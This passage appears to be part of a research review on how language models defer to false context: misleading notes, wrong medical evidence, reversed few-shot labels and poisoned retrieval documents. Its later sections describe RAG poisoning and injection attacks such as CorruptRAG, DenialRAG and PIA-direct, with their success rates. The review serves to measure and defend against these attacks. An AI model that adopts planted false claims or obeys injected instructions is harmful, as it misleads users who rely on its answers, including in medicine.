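*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of expressing a false fact, such as that London is the capital of France. The study covered 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and tested each model only on facts it had confirmed correctly unaided. Appeals to a reference work, formal phrasing and commands such as "Remember that ..." persuaded models more than average. Saying that London "might" be the capital, or that "my brother" believes it is, persuaded them less than average. The version with "definitely" was in neither the more persuasive nor the less persuasive group.

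Assertive notes beat hedged ones by 16 to 27 points on average in Ni's experiment, whereas Hussain and Nielbo's unanimous peers persuaded models less when they called themselves absolutely certain. The two results are compatible because Ni's assertive note is a plain statement without emphasis, so the comparison shows how much hedging weakens it. Hussain and Nielbo tested the effect of adding emphasis to a plain statement. The neutral result for "definitely" fits this pattern. People seldom insist that they are certain about something nobody disputes, so emphasis may suggest that a claim is contested, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

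### Before the question or after it

Moving a note changed its effect, and the direction depended on whether the note contained an argument. Averaged over organiser and participant, a bare note produced 21.7 per cent errors when it came after the options and 10.9 per cent when it came at the end of the system message, where an operator puts standing instructions. Attaching the false rationale reversed the order, with 67.2 per cent errors when the note came just before the question and 40.4 per cent when it came after the options.

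Placing a note in the system message rather than the user's message made little difference. A note at the end of the system message and one at the top of the user's message both come just before the question, and their effects differed by only 3 to 6 points. The note in the system message did less harm, although one might expect it to have more influence because that place is reserved for the operator. Studies that compare a system note with a remark at the end of the user's message therefore mostly measure the effect of position.

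Ni repeated the experiment with a prompt written by someone who had not seen the original. The false rationale again did much more harm before the question (61.5 per cent errors) than after the options (37.4 per cent). The bare note led to 12.5 per cent errors before the question and 15.0 per cent after the options, a difference in the same direction as in the original experiment but much smaller. The finding about arguments is therefore more robust than the finding about bare notes.

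Ni doesn't establish why position matters. One plausible explanation is that a model processes text in order. If the false argument comes first, it can affect how the model interprets the question and every option. If it comes last, the model has already processed the question without it and can compare the argument with the options. A bare letter contains no argument to affect that interpretation, and may be easier to copy when it is close to where the model answers. When Ni replaced the rationale with everyday sentences about soup and gardening, errors fell by 4 to 7 points compared with the bare note, so the rationale's length doesn't explain its effect.

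False arguments did the most harm in this experiment when they came before the question, as they would in a RAG system that puts retrieved documents first. Bare claims tend to work best after the answer options, which is where Ravikiran and Vohra put their one-sentence claims.

### An answer already in the conversation

Jeripity Venkata found that some models resisted a false sentence better when their own earlier answer was in the conversation. Ni tested whether the answer has to be the model's own. This experiment used boundary items, which the model got right only some of the time. Ni recorded the model's first answer with its reasoning, put all or part of it back in the prompt, and then added a note from another participant. The table gives the percentage of right first answers that were followed by a wrong final answer, and of wrong first answers that were followed by a right one.

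| Text before the note | Right answers lost: bare wrong note | Right answers lost: with false rationale | Wrong answers corrected: bare right note | Wrong answers corrected: with true rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 40.2 | 80.2 | 95.0 |
| The model's own reasoning and answer | 1.9 | 20.5 | 23.3 | 71.4 |
| The same text as another participant's solution | 1.0 | 16.1 | 44.8 | 80.0 |
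| The model's own answer without the reasoning | 8.4 | 30.9 | 43.9 | 89.7 |

The replayed text protected right answers about equally well whether Ni presented it as the model's own or as someone else's, so a preference for its own words isn't needed to explain why the model kept its answer. When a worked solution conflicted with an unsupported answer letter, the model chose the solution's answer. Similarly, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its answer much more often when one passage supported it.

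Replaying the model's own reasoning protected wrong answers as well as right ones. A bare note naming the right option corrected four wrong answers in five without the replay, but fewer than one in four with it. Part of this drop arose because the replay also made the model less likely to change its answer when there was no note. After allowing for that, the replay still lowered the correction rate by about 40 percentage points.

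A true rationale recovered most of the lost corrections, so an argument could still correct a model when a bare claim could not. The correction rates are less precise because there were few wrong first answers. Right answers were also protected less on questions whose answer key Claude Sonnet 5.5 had accepted, and the effect of the model's own replay against a false rationale was no longer clearly different from zero.

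### False evidence and bare answers in medicine

Medical questions are a harder test because wrong context can resemble the records and guidelines that a clinical system has to use. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) draws 10,932 questions from five existing medical datasets. For every wrong option, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false sentence that supports it. These sentences misstate a threshold, invent an exception, reverse a relationship, reinterpret a symptom or add a distracting detail. Each one appears as a plain fact, as a patient's belief, or as a statement from an authoritative source such as a guideline or discharge note.

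Eleven model configurations averaged 71.1 per cent correct on the original questions and 38.0 per cent when the prompt contained one false sentence. Of the answers that were originally right, 51.5 per cent changed, and 45.4 per cent changed to the option that the false sentence supported. When the prompt instead had a true sentence for the right option and a false one for every other option, only 18.7 per cent of the right answers changed, and average accuracy stayed about the same.

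False sentences credited to an authority overturned 69.5 per cent of right answers, compared with 65.2 per cent for plain statements and 18.5 per cent for patients' beliefs. Invented exceptions overturned 64.1 per cent and distracting details 20.9 per cent, but Zhou and colleagues did not vary the type of false content independently of how it was presented. In the benchmark's medical reasoning section, more than four in five distracting details came from patients, which may explain why such details overturned fewer answers.

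A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked 89 of the items. They judged that the official answer was still correct after the false sentence was added in 84.3 per cent of them, so a minority of the recorded failures may not be failures. The panel also reviewed 89 model responses and found that 38.2 per cent were wrong, incorporated the false claim and could cause serious harm. This figure does not estimate how often harm would occur in use, because 75 of the 89 responses were wrong, a higher share than in the benchmark as a whole.

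In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 of these questions to compare false evidence with a bare assertion. For one question, the evidence was a false statement about which duct drains a segment of the liver, and the assertion was "The correct answer is D." Both supported the same wrong option. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which each model chose that option.

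| Model | Nothing added | False evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 |

Of the questions GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, it switched to the wrong option on 16.6 per cent after seeing the false evidence and on 43.5 per cent after seeing the assertion. Random variation accounts for little of this effect. When Linzmayer and Elhadad asked the DeepSeek model some of the same questions again with nothing added, 5.2 per cent of its correct answers changed to the same wrong option, compared with 69.4 per cent after false evidence and 86.0 per cent after an assertion.

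Crediting an assertion to the patient weakened it even more here. It raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by only 4 points, compared with 53 for an assertion with no source and 71 for one credited to a guideline. Patients don't know the letters in an exam, so it is sensible to doubt one who "states that the correct answer is A". Clinical guidelines don't name exam letters either, yet the guideline wording had the largest effect.

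Ni found that a false rationale greatly strengthens an assertion, while Linzmayer and Elhadad found that evidence has less effect than an assertion. The results differ because Ni added the rationale to a named answer, whereas Linzmayer and Elhadad replaced the named answer with evidence. A model that reads a false statement about the liver still has to work out which option it supports, and may decide that the rest of the case outweighs it. An assertion names the option, and in an exam question the words "the correct answer is" also resemble an answer key. The contrast is not absolute, because some of the evidence does name a diagnosis. For example, one sentence invents a five-day threshold for mania and concludes that the case fits bipolar I disorder. Neither experiment tested the same questions with an assertion alone, evidence alone and both together, which would show how much each contributes.

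Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied a source's authority and the quality of its evidence at the same time. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then read a counter-claim and rated them again. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (a = 1) to the World Health Organization (a = 4), and the evidence from a small pilot study (e = 1) to a large randomised trial (e = 4). Qi and Lerman measure persuasion by what they call trust elasticity:

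trust elasticity = (points moved toward the counter-claim) / (a · e)

When the evidence was weak, a higher-ranking source moved the models further. On clearly false claims, elasticities were reported as near zero for every model, from 0.024 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.264 for Llama-3.3-70B. But dividing by a · e makes large movements look small. A model that moved one point in all 16 combinations would score only 0.27, so Llama's figure is equivalent to moving about a point every time, and Qwen's to about a tenth of a point.

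All the models moved further on exaggerated or overly absolute claims, where moving can be the right response. The clearly false claims that Qi and Lerman used include familiar controversies such as 5G, which probably appear many times in the models' training data. MedMisBench's false thresholds and exceptions are far more obscure, which may be why they did so much more damage.

### Differences between models and the effect of reasoning

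Models respond very differently to the same sentence. The table shows Kumar and Chopra's results when a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer to a trivia question.

| Model | Wrong answers with no source named (%) | Right answers changed by the source (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2 | 82.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0 | 62.9 |
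| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Accuracy does not predict these differences well. Grok made far fewer mistakes than Qwen3.5 but gave up its right answers about twice as often. Gemini was the most accurate and gave up its right answers least often, although these results exclude more than a fifth of its replies, which Kumar and Chopra's software could not read.

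In MedMisBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original questions (83.5 per cent) but abandoned 65.0 per cent of its right answers after one false sentence. GPT-5.4, with an accuracy of 81.3 per cent, abandoned 36.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 was the less resistant of the two in the previous test, which differs from MedMisBench in subject, in answer format and in whether the prompt asserts an answer or supplies false evidence. A model's resistance to one kind of wrong context is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

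More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Zhou and colleagues tested four commercial models at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, the share of right answers that one false sentence overturned fell from 39.6 to 36.1 per cent in GPT-5.4 and from 42.6 to 39.9 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It rose from 61.7 to 65.0 per cent in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5 to 54.0 per cent in the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

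Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets right without false context, and the additional right answers are probably easier to overturn. This effect is too small to explain Flash-Lite's result. With reasoning, its accuracy without false context rose from 71.0 to 77.6 per cent. Even if false context had overturned every additional right answer, and the others as often as before, the share overturned would have risen to only about 43 per cent, but it rose to 54 per cent.

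In Hussain and Nielbo's peer experiment, reasoning helped mainly on questions whose answers could be derived, but a medical threshold has to be recalled. A model cannot work out by careful reasoning that mania requires a week of symptoms rather than five days, and if it accepts five days, it may reason correctly from there to the wrong diagnosis.

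## Solved examples with wrong answers

Unlike a false note or document, few-shot demonstrations contain no claim about the question being asked, so they change the answer only if the model carries a pattern over from them.

Suppose a prompt asks a model to label the sentiment of film reviews as POS or NEG, and contains the examples below. The layout follows Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025).

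| Review | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a superb cast | NEG |
| Two hours of my life I want back | POS |
| The dullest script of the year | POS |
| I would happily see it again tomorrow | ? |

A model that judges the last review answers POS, and one that copies the rule answers NEG. Experimenters usually score answers by the ordinary meaning of the labels. If a model judges reviews correctly with probability a and applies the reversed rule to a share f of them, then

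accuracy = (1 − f) · a + f · (1 − a)

The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B labelled 92.5 per cent of film-review sentences correctly when given eight correct examples, but only 47.4 per cent when given eight reversed ones, which gives an f of 0.53. A confused model that guessed would also score about 50 per cent, but tasks with more labels can separate copying from confusion. When Krishna Kumar gave the same model news stories to sort into four topics, wrong examples cut accuracy from 85.6 to 43.9 per cent. Only 20.8 per cent of the answers matched the altered rule, while another 35 per cent were wrong in some other way.

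Krishna Kumar's "semantic override rate" counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate is always zero and does not support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that small models cannot reverse their labels at all. The accuracies are better evidence.

### Why larger models copied more

Early results suggested that examples can help a model even when their labels are wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models examples with random labels, on up to 26 datasets, and scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Random labels are a mild test, since on a two-label task they are right half the time. When every label was wrong, the model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples. Replacing the labels with random English words typically lowered scores by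 5 to 16 points more than random labels did. The examples evidently helped largely by showing which answers were allowed.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed a growing share of the labels in prompts that contained 16 examples of each label. The accuracy of small models barely changed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of the largest models, fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with all labels reversed. It applied the reversed rule about 84 per cent of the time, according to the formula above.

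This is a problem for the idea that more capable models are more resistant, because one of the best models at the tasks gave up far more right answers than the weak ones did. A second ability, inferring a rule from examples, explains much of this. Wei and colleagues also replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn what they meant only from the examples. Larger models did this much better, so this ability improved along with the ability to judge a review.

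Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two skills against each other in four sizes of Qwen3. Each prompt had twelve examples of a simple distinction, such as animals against food, and came in one version with the ordinary label words and one with the words swapped. For each version they calculated a margin m, the log-probability of the label that the examples imply minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the two margins is the pull of the examples, and half their difference is the pull of the words' meaning:

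R = (m_ordinary + m_swapped) / 2

P = (m_ordinary − m_swapped) / 2

| Parameters (billions) | Pull of the examples (R) | Pull of the meaning (P) | Margin with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

The largest model copied the wrong rule more readily than the smallest, even though it had the strongest grasp of what the words mean. Its P was more than twice the smallest model's, but its R was nearly four times as large. Its margin of 1.05 makes the swapped label about 2.9 times as likely as the ordinary one, whereas the smallest model gave the two labels about equal probability.

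Copying probably has no sharp size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters can learn altered labels from examples. The number of examples also matters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

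Training also changes how readily a model copies. Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent with reversed labels, but versions with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels. Instruction tuning doesn't always have the effect it had on PaLM. Gao and Gao found that it raised both R and P in Qwen3-4B to about 2.5 times their original values, leaving the ratio between them almost unchanged.

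### False induction heads

A model that copies a wrong label may have worked out the right one first. To look for evidence of this, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, compared prompts that differed only in whether the examples had correct labels. In the wrong version, every example of a class had the same wrong label. They used 14 classification datasets and up to 40 examples. At 40 examples, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones. It was copying the wrong labels and not just guessing, because on tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label that the examples gave for a class about twice as often as it had with no examples.

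A model normally converts the numbers from its last layer into probabilities for the next word. Halawi and colleagues applied the same conversion to the numbers from each earlier layer to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were correct or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones.

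Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent and lowered its accuracy with correct ones by 1.5 points. Halawi and colleagues then switched off only the attention heads in those layers, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Accuracy with wrong examples rose almost as much, to 47.6 per cent. Switching off only the layers' other main component, which processes each word separately, raised it to just 38.0 per cent.

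Halawi and colleagues suspected that some late attention heads copy wrong labels from the examples. In a toy task where the examples label vegetables as "sport", these heads respond to the word "beet" by attending to the labels that follow "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and then raise the probability of "sport". The researchers call them false induction heads, after the induction heads that continue repeated sequences in ordinary text. They removed the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly on the toy task, about 1 per cent of the total. The accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones shrank by 38.9 per cent on average across the 14 real datasets, with little loss when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads had hardly any benefit.

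This is good causal evidence that the heads contribute to copying, but most of the gap remained. Stopping early gave 47.7 per cent, far below the 65.5 per cent the model scored with correct examples, so the early layers did not hold a complete right answer that later layers spoiled. Stopping early helped much less in the two other models with full figures, adding 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the early layers did no better than chance. The right answer in the early layers therefore seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the label words.

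Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a related failure that occurs without a reversed rule. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters were given eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. They preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 86 per cent after a balanced set of examples. Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model with balanced examples, scored zero with eight "cat" labels and 42 per cent with seven. A single correctly labelled example just before the question raised accuracy from zero to 100 per cent, but the same example at the start of the list had no effect.

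In another version, the examples had a mix of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2 per cent on "dog". Liu argues that false induction heads cannot fully explain this, because there is no single wrong label to copy. The models seem to treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of permitted answers, much as Min and colleagues' results suggested.

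Liu also reports that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favoured the right answer almost every time before later layers reversed it, which looks like a cleaner version of Halawi and colleagues' result. However, the score covers only descriptions of dogs, so a layer that favoured "dog" for every description would score just as well. With balanced examples, accuracy also fell after the middle layers, to 49 per cent at the end, so the middle layers were probably less able to identify the right answer than their score suggests.

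### Wrong worked solutions

Examples for harder tasks often include the reasoning as well as the answer, and either can be wrong. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, made two kinds of faulty example. One kind kept the correct reasoning but gave a wrong answer, such as a random number for a school maths problem. The other kept the right answer but had faulty steps, with plus and minus swapped or dates shifted by 30 days.

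Four or five faulty examples made little difference to accuracy. With 40, both wrong answers and faulty steps with right answers cut accuracy roughly in half on the maths problems and on questions about dates. On a yes-or-no task about whether a coin is still heads up, wrong answers did the most damage, because the model could learn to swap "yes" and "no", while faulty steps with right answers did little harm. Random numbers in the maths examples follow no rule the model could learn, so the fall in accuracy on those problems is better described as disruption than as copying.

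Competent models may largely ignore a few examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) added noise to four or eight worked solutions and tested Qwen2.5 models on school and competition maths. Accuracy seldom fell much, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with heavy noise than with clean examples. Clean examples didn't improve these models' answers either, which may be why noisy ones did little harm.

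A model can also write its own faulty examples. In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and Li, 2023), GPT-3.5 invented and solved five similar problems before answering each maths question. All five examples were correct for 13 of 20 questions it answered correctly, but for only 2 of 20 it answered wrongly. The faulty examples may have misled the model, or it may have lacked the skill that both the examples and the question required.

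### Correct examples that lower accuracy

An example can make a model less accurate even when nothing in it is false. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, rewrote examples and kept every label correct. "I can say this film is wonderful" became "I can't say this film is wonderful", with the label changed to negative. They also added irrelevant numbers to maths problems, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asks only how many there are. As they rewrote more of the 32 sentiment examples, the models became less accurate on ordinary reviews, and some did worse than with no examples. Accuracy fell most for smaller models and on harder tasks.

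Larger models were less vulnerable here, but more vulnerable to reversed labels. Both results make sense if larger models are better at finding the rule behind a set of examples. That rule is still correct in Qiu and colleagues' prompts, where the odd wording distracts from it, but Wei and colleagues' prompts reverse it.

Worked examples can also mislead models trained to reason at length. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models worked solutions to problems that closely resembled the one they had to solve. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. The drops on GPQA were smaller, at 4 to 8 points with three examples. In one case, the example's rule was that no two neighbours could be chosen, while the new problem's rule was that no three chairs in a row could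 be chosen. The model applied the example's rule, which was correct for the example, to the new problem.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with up to 128 worked solutions. Reasoning models generally improved as the number of solutions grew. Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2 per cent on geometry with 16 solutions to 73.1 per cent with 128. Models without reasoning training were unstable, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 sometimes got worse.

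How the researchers chose examples may explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues searched for the most similar problems, but Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks, the most similar examples worked worse than dissimilar or unselected ones. Two problems can have similar wording but need different methods. Where a dataset included worked solutions, Chung and colleagues used those, so the improvement doesn't show how reasoning models would respond to 128 wrong solutions.

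### Whether copying a wrong example is deference

Deference means giving the answer stated in the context, but solved examples only imply an answer. Whether a model should accept the implied answer depends on why the labels are wrong. If an annotator mislabels 5 per cent of reviews at random, the chance that all eight examples in a prompt are wrong is 0.05 to the eighth power, about 4 in 100 billion. A reader who sees eight wrong labels should therefore favour reversed labels over random error by more than 25,000 to 1, even if they expected only one prompt in a million to use reversed labels.

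A model that infers a reversed rule from eight reversed examples has reasoned well, but the examples don't show whether the user wants the rule. They would look the same whether the user had a dataset in which "positive" means that a complaint was upheld or had accidentally swapped two columns in a spreadsheet.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote its longest reasoning when 75 per cent of the sentiment examples had wrong labels, and less when all of them did. Consistently reversed labels were apparently easier to make sense of than a mixture, which neither a reversed rule nor ordinary carelessness would explain.

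Researchers score the same behaviour in opposite ways, depending on what they assume the user wants. In the work on symbol tuning, a model gets a perfect score by always following reversed labels. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) explicitly instructs models to pursue an unusual objective, so a model that gives the ordinary correct answer has ignored the user. Halawi and colleagues treat copying wrong answers from the prompt as harmful, which is fair for their example of an inexperienced programmer whose prompt repeats the same mistake.

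Models' tendency to follow examples over what they learned in training can also correct their errors. A vision-language model shown a picture of a three-legged peacock may answer that it has two legs, because birds normally do. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 16 correctly answered examples before such questions in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 27.2 points in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 in the 32-billion version, with smaller gains in smaller models. The examples helped little when a model lacked the underlying visual skill. Larger models are more receptive to examples, which helps or harms them depending on whether the examples are right.

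Competence at a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will resist wrong examples of it. Competence may help against distracting wording and a handful of noisy solutions, but when the labels were reversed, the more capable models copied them more. These comparisons are mostly between models, and they don't establish whether a given model copies less on the reviews it finds easy. The prompts also leave unclear whether the user wants the model to follow the examples. If a prompt states the rule and then shows examples that break it, a model that follows the examples is disobeying the user. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) summarises a study of this kind by Camassa and Shiller. After enough contradictory examples, models followed the pattern instead of the instruction, and their scores on standard capability benchmarks did not predict well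 which models would do so.

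## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

A poisoned document states an answer to the question, whereas a solved example only implies one. An attack with such a document works only if the search step returns it and the model then gives the answer it contains. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, of which only the second concerns deference.

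Researchers usually report a single number that mixes the two, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (questions answered with the planted answer) / (all targeted questions)

If the model seldom gives the planted answer without seeing the document, the attack's success rate is roughly the share of questions for which the search returns the document, multiplied by the share of those for which the model follows it. Either share can make the rate low, so a low rate doesn't by itself measure how readily the model defers to the document. In one of Zou and colleagues' comparisons, one planted text only repeated the question. The search returned it every time, but it contained no answer to follow, and the success rate was 3 per cent. Another text was optimised to sway the model, but the search never returned it, and the rate was 2 per cent.

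Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, reports retrieval and the model's response separately. He planted one naturally written false passage for each of 921 questions and tested a standard RAG system built on GPT-5-mini. The search returned the passage for about 61.5 per cent of the questions, and the model gave the passage's false answer on 52.1 per cent of those. The attack's overall success rate was 32.8 per cent, which understates by more than a third how often the model accepted a false passage once it was retrieved.

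### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add text to the collection, for example by editing a wiki or publishing a web page, but cannot see the collection or query the model. They used three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and planted five short texts in each for every one of 100 questions. Eight models, including GPT-4, gave the planted answer 88 to 99 per cent of the time.

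These rates come from an unusually one-sided prompt. The system passed five passages to the model, and between 89 and 100 per cent of them were planted, so the model had little besides its memory to contradict them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider it unrealistic that an attacker could plant so many texts. In their check of 50 questions without an attack, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, so five planted texts easily outnumber the genuine evidence.

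The CorruptRAG attack plants one document per question, which presents the correct answer as out of date. Korn reports that it succeeded on 95 to 97 per cent of questions from Natural Questions in the original experiments. In Korn's test it succeeded on 83.0 per cent, even though only one of the model's ten passages was planted.

Published success rates can overstate the danger of an attack. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, point out that most experiments use very short documents, whereas working systems cut longer documents into chunks and may split the planted text. They also found that slightly rewording the question could halve an attack's effectiveness, but they then trained a model to write texts that withstand both problems. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report success rates of 61 to 91 per cent with single documents on four small open models. However,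 their collection for Natural Questions held fewer than 130 genuine passages for 100 questions, so the planted documents had little competition in the search.

### The most effective attack depends on the model

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compared five single-document attacks on eight models. PoisonedRAG, cut down to one text, simply asserts the wrong answer. AuthChain adds invented experts or institutions, and CorruptRAG claims that the facts have changed. Their own attack, DenialRAG, names the right answer and explains it away as a misconception. The fifth attack, PIA-direct, resembles an instruction more than evidence, so its success comes partly from models obeying it rather than believing a claim.

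The table averages their success rates, in per cent, over three sets of 100 questions.

| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | PIA-direct | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 84.7 | 49.3 | 77.3 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.3 | 72.7 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.3 | 60.0 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 52.0 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 52.3 |
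| GPT-5.2 | 53.7 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 54.7 | 78.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3 | 44.3 | 37.3 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

The search step does not depend on the answering model, so differences within a column mostly reflect how readily each model follows a document. No model is the most resistant in every column. GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer about half as often as Mistral-7B when the document denied the right answer, but slightly more often when the document claimed that the facts had changed. Testing with DenialRAG alone would make GPT-5.5 look far safer than it is.

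Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can check a flat contradiction against its memory, but cannot check a claim that its memory is out of date. If so, the model cannot distinguish a planted update from the genuine corrections that people want a RAG system to use. This explanation is untested because they did not measure the models' prior knowledge. GPT-5.2 was also more vulnerable than GPT-4o to all five attacks, so newer versions are not always more resistant.

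The scoring probably inflates these numbers. Zhurekbay and colleagues count a success whenever the wrong answer appears in the reply, even if the reply rejects it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same replies in two ways. With one planted passage per question, Llama-3-8B's replies contained the planted answer on 60 of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining several facts. A judge model labelled only 35 of the replies as endorsing it and left another 9 undecided. Even with nothing planted, 17 replies contained the wrong answer. The inflation isn't always large. For CorruptRAG on GPT-5-mini, Korn excluded replies that reached the correct answer and still found almost the same success rate as Zhurekbay and colleagues did on questions from the same dataset.

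### What success rates can say about competence

None of these evaluations separates the questions a model can answer without documents from the ones it can't. Zou and colleagues included questions that their system got wrong before the attack, which were 17 to 30 per cent of the total. Zhurekbay and colleagues removed such questions, and Korn reports results with and without them. But a system that answered correctly before the attack had genuine documents and may have read the answer in them. Korn even selected questions for which the search found a document containing the answer.

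*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing test. Llama-3.1-8B answered 37.2 per cent of its HotpotQA questions correctly without documents and 49.1 per cent with genuine ones. The attack planted ten documents per question and succeeded on 76.1 per cent of questions, even with a filter for unusual documents.

These totals set a lower limit on how many correct answers the model abandoned, assuming that both figures cover the same questions. Let a be the share of questions the model answers correctly alone and s the attack success rate. The attack can succeed on at most 1 − a of the questions without touching a correct unaided answer, so

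share of correct unaided answers lost ≥ (s + a − 1) / a

With a = 0.372 and s = 0.761, the model lost at least 36 per cent of its correct unaided answers. It therefore deferred to planted documents even on some questions it could answer without them, although some of its correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

The totals don't show whether competence protected the model, because two opposite patterns would produce the same attack success rate. If the model lost 36 per cent of its correct answers, the attack succeeded on every question it couldn't answer alone, and competence protected it strongly. If it lost all of its correct answers, the attack succeeded on only 62 per cent of the remaining questions, and the model deferred to the poisoned documents more often on questions it could answer alone. Researchers could tell these patterns apart by asking each question again without documents,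 then reporting the attack's success rate separately for questions the model answered correctly and those it didn't.

### One document against many

Planted documents often succeed even when genuine ones outnumber them, although a reader would normally side with the majority of independent sources. Zhurekbay and colleagues added genuine passages to a prompt that always contained one DenialRAG document. With no genuine passages, Mistral-7B gave the planted answer on 87 per cent of questions, and with 19 it did so on 93 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 86 to 83 per cent.

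This is plausible because the 19 passages do not all support the right answer. Zhang and colleagues' count suggests that many retrieved passages share a topic with the question without answering it. The planted document addresses the question directly and may be one of only a few passages that do.

Repetition still helps an attacker. When Dahal and Xiong planted five passages per question instead of one, the number of HotpotQA replies containing the planted answer rose from 60 to 96 out of 100. In all 96 cases, at least one planted passage could produce the wrong answer without the other planted ones. The extra copies may still have mattered, because the model receives only five passages and the planted ones displace most of the genuine ones. When four planted passages are removed, few genuine passages are left to contradict the fifth. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, was about as vulnerable,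 with 57 replies containing the planted answer after one planted passage and 95 after five.

How a system reads its sources can matter more than the number of sources. Korn tested GPT-5-mini in four system designs. A standard system reads ten passages once, and an agentic system can search again before it answers. A debate system gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, and the copies then argue. In a recursive system, the model writes code to search and compare about 2,600 passages. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, on questions where the planted document reached the system and the system had answered correctly without it.

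| Design | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Agentic | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Debate | 44.7 | 45.5 |
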